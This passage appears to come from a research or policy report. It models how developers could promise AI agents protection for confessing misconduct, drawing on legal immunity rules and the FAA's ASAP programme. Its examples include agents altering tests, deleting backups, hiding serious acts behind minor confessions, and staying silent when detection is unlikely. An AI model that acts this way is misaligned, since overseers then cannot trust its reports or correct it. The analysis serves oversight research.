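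Otunyo's case also provides a little evidence about how such terms affect people. Police arrested him for bank fraud and seized his phone in August 2018. On 2 October he heard the terms and decided not to talk. A month later he did talk, and gave investigators the phone's password, not knowing that the FBI had unlocked the phone a week earlier. He said he hoped to get a visa by cooperating. The appeals court later upheld his conviction and noted that he had signed an agreement allowing derivative use, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. This is only one case, and he may have had other reasons for hesitating, but he confessed only when he expected to gain something substantial.

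Prosecutors use the derivative-use clause partly to save themselves work. According to the letter in *United States v. Oruche*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the clause was "necessary in order to eliminate the necessity for a Kastigar hearing". The judge required a hearing anyway, because of the letter's wording and because the defendant's lawyer had wrongly advised him that nobody could use his statements against him in any way. A developer that intends to use logs found through confessions should tell its agents so, as plainly as the prosecutor told Otunyo about the shovel.

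### Four rules for a log

A developer could treat the log of 12 May in at least four ways. The table covers the case where the developer wants to penalise the agent, for example by withdrawing it from service.

| Rule | Can the developer use the log for a penalty? | Closest rule for people |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | Yes, because the log is older than the confession | Proffer letters |
| But-for rule | Only if it would have found the log without the confession | *Kastigar*, and company discipline under ASAP |
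| Repair-and-warning rule | No, but it can fix the damage and warn anyone affected | FAA action on accepted ASAP reports |
| Search-saved rule | Only if the confession saved little searching | None of those above |

The date rule is the easiest to apply because the developer only has to compare two timestamps. Under the but-for rule, the developer has to keep records and run tests to show what prompted its search.

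The repair-and-warning rule avoids most of this work. Once the agent confesses to altering the test, the developer gives up any penalty for that act, so it no longer matters what led the engineer to the log. But the developer must not count retraining as repair, or the agent loses much of what the rule seemed to offer.

The search-saved rule would protect a log if finding it without the confession would have taken more than, say, 100 hours of staff time. This would protect the most useful confessions, and a developer can estimate the search time without asking about anyone's motives. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed search method. The rule would protect the log of 12 May if the developer assumed random reading (about 42,000 hours), but not if it assumed a targeted search for altered tests (about 42 hours).

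### When confessing pays

A simple model, devised for this report, helps to compare these rules. Suppose an agent has done something wrong. It gains b by admitting this instead of denying it, and loses L if the developer uses the log against it. The developer finds and uses the log with probability q if the agent stays silent, and finds it with probability 1 if the agent confesses.

An agent that stays silent has an expected payoff of −qL. Under the date rule, one that confesses gets b − L. Confessing therefore pays only if

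b − L > −qL, or b > (1 − q)L.

Let b be 1 and L be 10. In the running example, where staff read 1% of logs at random, q is 0.01 and (1 − q)L is 9.9. The agent would get −9 by confessing and −0.1 by staying silent, so it should stay silent. If the log is already near the front of a review queue, q might be 0.95, and (1 − q)L falls to 0.5. The agent would still get −9 by confessing but −9.5 by staying silent, so it should confess. The break-even point is q = 1 − b/L, or 0.9.

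The factor (1 − q) also measures how much the confession helps the developer, since it raises the chance of finding the log from q to 1. Under the date rule, the agent's extra expected loss therefore rises with the value of its confession. The rule discourages agents from confessing about logs that the developer would almost never have found, while still drawing confessions about logs it was going to read anyway.

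The developer could try to fix this with a more thorough search, but it would have to be very thorough. Even with the best judge in Zhong and colleagues' test, and staff who read every log it flagged, q would be at most 0.86. The developer could instead halve the penalty for agents that confess. An agent would then do better by confessing whenever q was above 0.4, but that still excludes the log of 12 May.

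This table shows how much the agent gains or loses by confessing instead of staying silent, again with b = 1 and L = 10.

| Rule | q = 0.01 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | −8.9 | +0.5 |
| But-for rule | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Repair-and-warning rule | +1.1 | +10.5 |
| Search-saved rule | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The but-for figures assume that the developer reproduces the original chance of discovery exactly, for instance by re-running its whole review process once. The agent then faces the same risk from the log whether or not it confesses, so confessing leaves it better off by b. If the developer may instead use any log whose chance of discovery was above a fixed threshold, confessing can leave the agent worse off. With a threshold of 0.5 and q = 0.6, for example, an agent that confesses gets −9 and one that stays silent gets −6. For these values of b and L, the threshold must be at least 0.9 to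 ensure that confessing never leaves the agent worse off.

The figures for the search-saved rule assume that hard-to-find logs are unlikely to come to light and that easy-to-find ones are likely to. This assumption fails if a developer could find altered tests in 42 hours but has no plan to look. The rule would then leave the log unprotected even though q was still 0.01, and the agent would be 8.9 worse off for confessing, as under the date rule. Search time is useful evidence about q, but a promise based on it alone wrongly leaves the agent unprotected whenever the developer could easily have searched but would not have.

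The repair-and-warning rule gives the strongest incentive to confess, but the developer gives up the penalties it could otherwise have imposed. At q = 0.01 it gives up an expected penalty of only 0.1, because it would hardly ever have caught the agent, while at q = 0.95 it gives up 9.5. The rule is therefore much easier to adopt for a developer with poor monitoring than for one with good monitoring. The rule also depends on excluding retraining from "repair". If retraining lowers the agent's payoff by 2, then at q = 0.01 the agent does better by staying silent (−0.1) than by confessing (−1).

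The rules for people fit this pattern reasonably well. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes ASAP as aimed at events that the FAA or company managers would probably not otherwise learn about, so q is low, and accepted reports get broad protection. People who sign proffer letters have often already been arrested, as Otunyo had, so q may be high, and they can hope for a large b, such as a shorter sentence. Prosecutors can therefore offer them a narrow promise and still get confessions. An agent whose log nobody has read is in the same position as someone reporting to ASAP, so it would be a mistake to offer it the terms of a proffer letter.

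### Whether a promise can influence a model

One objection is that models don't weigh up offers as suspects do. Training shapes their behavior, and a promise may have no effect on them. Lee and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, trained models to report misconduct without promising them anything.

The model above applies even if the agent doesn't understand promises, because in training b and L can be rewards and penalties. OpenAI scores answers and confessions separately, which sets L at zero and makes b positive. The confession grader doesn't need to know the right answer, so Barak and colleagues suggest adding confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises. An AI trained this way would very often be rewarded for honest confessions and rarely penalized on the basis of a found log. It might keep confessing out of habit. But if the penalties applied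 only to serious misconduct, it could instead learn to confess to everything except serious misconduct.

The date rule can cause trouble even if nothing the developer does changes any model's behaviour. Suppose two candidate models each alter tests in 100 runs. One confesses to 90 of them and the other to 10, and staff read 1% of the remaining logs. The developer will find about 90 altered tests by the first model and 11 by the second. If it counts all of them, the honest model will look about eight times worse, and the developer will withdraw it. After several rounds of this, only models that stay silent would be left. The developer can avoid this by comparing models only on logs that it found without their confessions.

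A promise matters more directly for a model that reads it and takes it into account. There is some evidence that models do respond to offers, such as the two Gemini models that claimed a bounty, but two acceptances cannot show how a model would react to a promise about logs. The model would also have to believe the promise. Suppose the developer adopts the but-for rule and the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will keep its word. If it breaks its word, it uses the log regardless. Confessing then pays only if

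b > (1 − p)(1 − q)L.

With b = 1, L = 10 and q = 0.01, confessing is the better choice only if p is above about 0.9. An agent that thought the developer 80% likely to keep its promise would do better by staying silent.

Several features of ASAP make its promise easier to believe. Employees have a representative on the committee that decides whether to accept a report. The company explains the programme in writing at least two weeks before it begins. Any party can withdraw, but withdrawal does not harm people who relied on the terms, and the committee finishes handling the reports it has already received under those terms. A developer could copy all of this, for example by giving an outsider a vote on whether a log is protected and by publishing its rule before asking for confessions. These steps don't guarantee that a model will believe the developer, but it has little reason to believe a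 promise made without them.

### Retraining on a found log

If the developer retrains the agent on the log of 12 May so that it stops altering tests, the agent might become less willing to confess next time. The confession experiments do not show whether it would, because Barak and colleagues did not penalise the model for anything its confessions revealed.

The effect on reporting probably depends largely on what the developer includes in the training. If the developer trains on the run alone and penalises the edit, nothing in that example directly discourages confessing, because the confession is not part of the text. If the developer joins the run and the confession into one transcript and gives it a low score, the training discourages both. OpenAI scores the two separately, which avoids this problem within a single training example. But a model could still learn, more slowly, from documents,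 prompts or its own notes that agents which confess tend to get retrained.

A developer could test this fairly cheaply, using a design suggested here. The developer would take two copies of a model trained to confess and penalise each for the same number of altered tests, matched for seriousness. For one copy, the penalised runs would be ones found through confessions. For the other, they would come from a random sample, so that confessing did not affect the chance of a penalty. The developer would then put both copies in new situations and compare how often they confessed to misconduct. About 680 runs with misconduct from each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the confession rate from 90% to 85%. The developer should repeat the test with prompts that describe how it uses found logs, since a model might change its behaviour only when it knows the policy.

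Until someone has good results from such a test, the cautious course is to retrain on misconduct that the developer found independently, or on new examples that the developer would have written anyway. But if an agent confesses to breaking into outside systems, the developer may have to retrain or withdraw it immediately. The developer can list such exceptions in advance, as ASAP does for crime and falsification, but should expect few confessions to the acts on the list. In the model, L stays high for these acts, so the agent does better by staying silent when q is low.

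### Confessing as a shield

If a developer carelessly promises not to penalise an agent for anything in the logs named in the agent's confession, the agent could protect all its records by naming every log. Suppose an agent has altered tests in five of its 2,000 runs. It confesses that it may have altered tests in any of them and lists all 2,000. The developer can then no longer penalise the agent for anything in those logs.

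The but-for rule is much less vulnerable to a broad confession. Random sampling would still open about 20 of the agent's 2,000 logs, and the developer could use whatever it found there, because the sampling did not depend on the confession's list. If the developer also reads the other 1,980 because of the confession, it cannot use those for a penalty. But as long as its ordinary searches continue unchanged, it loses no evidence it would have had if the agent had stayed silent. A broad confession can still make proof harder, since the developer may have to account for every log on the list. A schedule of planned searches, fixed before the confession, would remove most of this difficulty.

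The repair-and-warning rule needs more protection against the same trick, because it bars penalties however the developer finds the log. The developer could limit the rule to acts that the agent describes specifically. But that would leave out an honest agent that remembers altering a test but not when, so it might be better to require the agent to be as specific as its memory and records allow. An honesty reward would also help, since a list of 2,000 runs with five true entries is 0.25% accurate and should earn very little.

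An agent that learns its log is next for review could confess just before a reviewer opens it. Under the but-for rule it would gain only b, but under the repair-and-warning rule it would escape the penalty. ASAP's approach to late reports would work well here. The developer could accept a late confession if nobody else had evidence of the misconduct, and refuse one that came after a monitor had flagged the log. The developer should also accept confessions only to acts the agent has already committed, so that it cannot confess in advance to altering tests. ASAP's committee can refuse a report when the same person repeats a violation it has already dealt with.

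An agent might also confess to something small to hide something worse. It could admit that it changed a test's expected value but not that it deleted a backup in the same run. Under the reasoning in *Hubbell*, the promise would cover the deletion too. The developer can state in advance that an agent loses this protection if it deliberately conceals serious misconduct, much as the immunity statute lets prosecutors charge a witness who lies. But the developer should need good evidence that the omission was deliberate, because the agent may not have noticed what it had done.

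One agent's confession should not protect another agent. If an ASAP report reveals a possible violation by a colleague who has not reported it, the committee can invite him to submit his own report. His report receives the same consideration if he submits it in time, but otherwise the FAA can investigate him. A developer that finds a second agent approving the altered test could likewise ask that agent for its own account before deciding whether to use the log against it.
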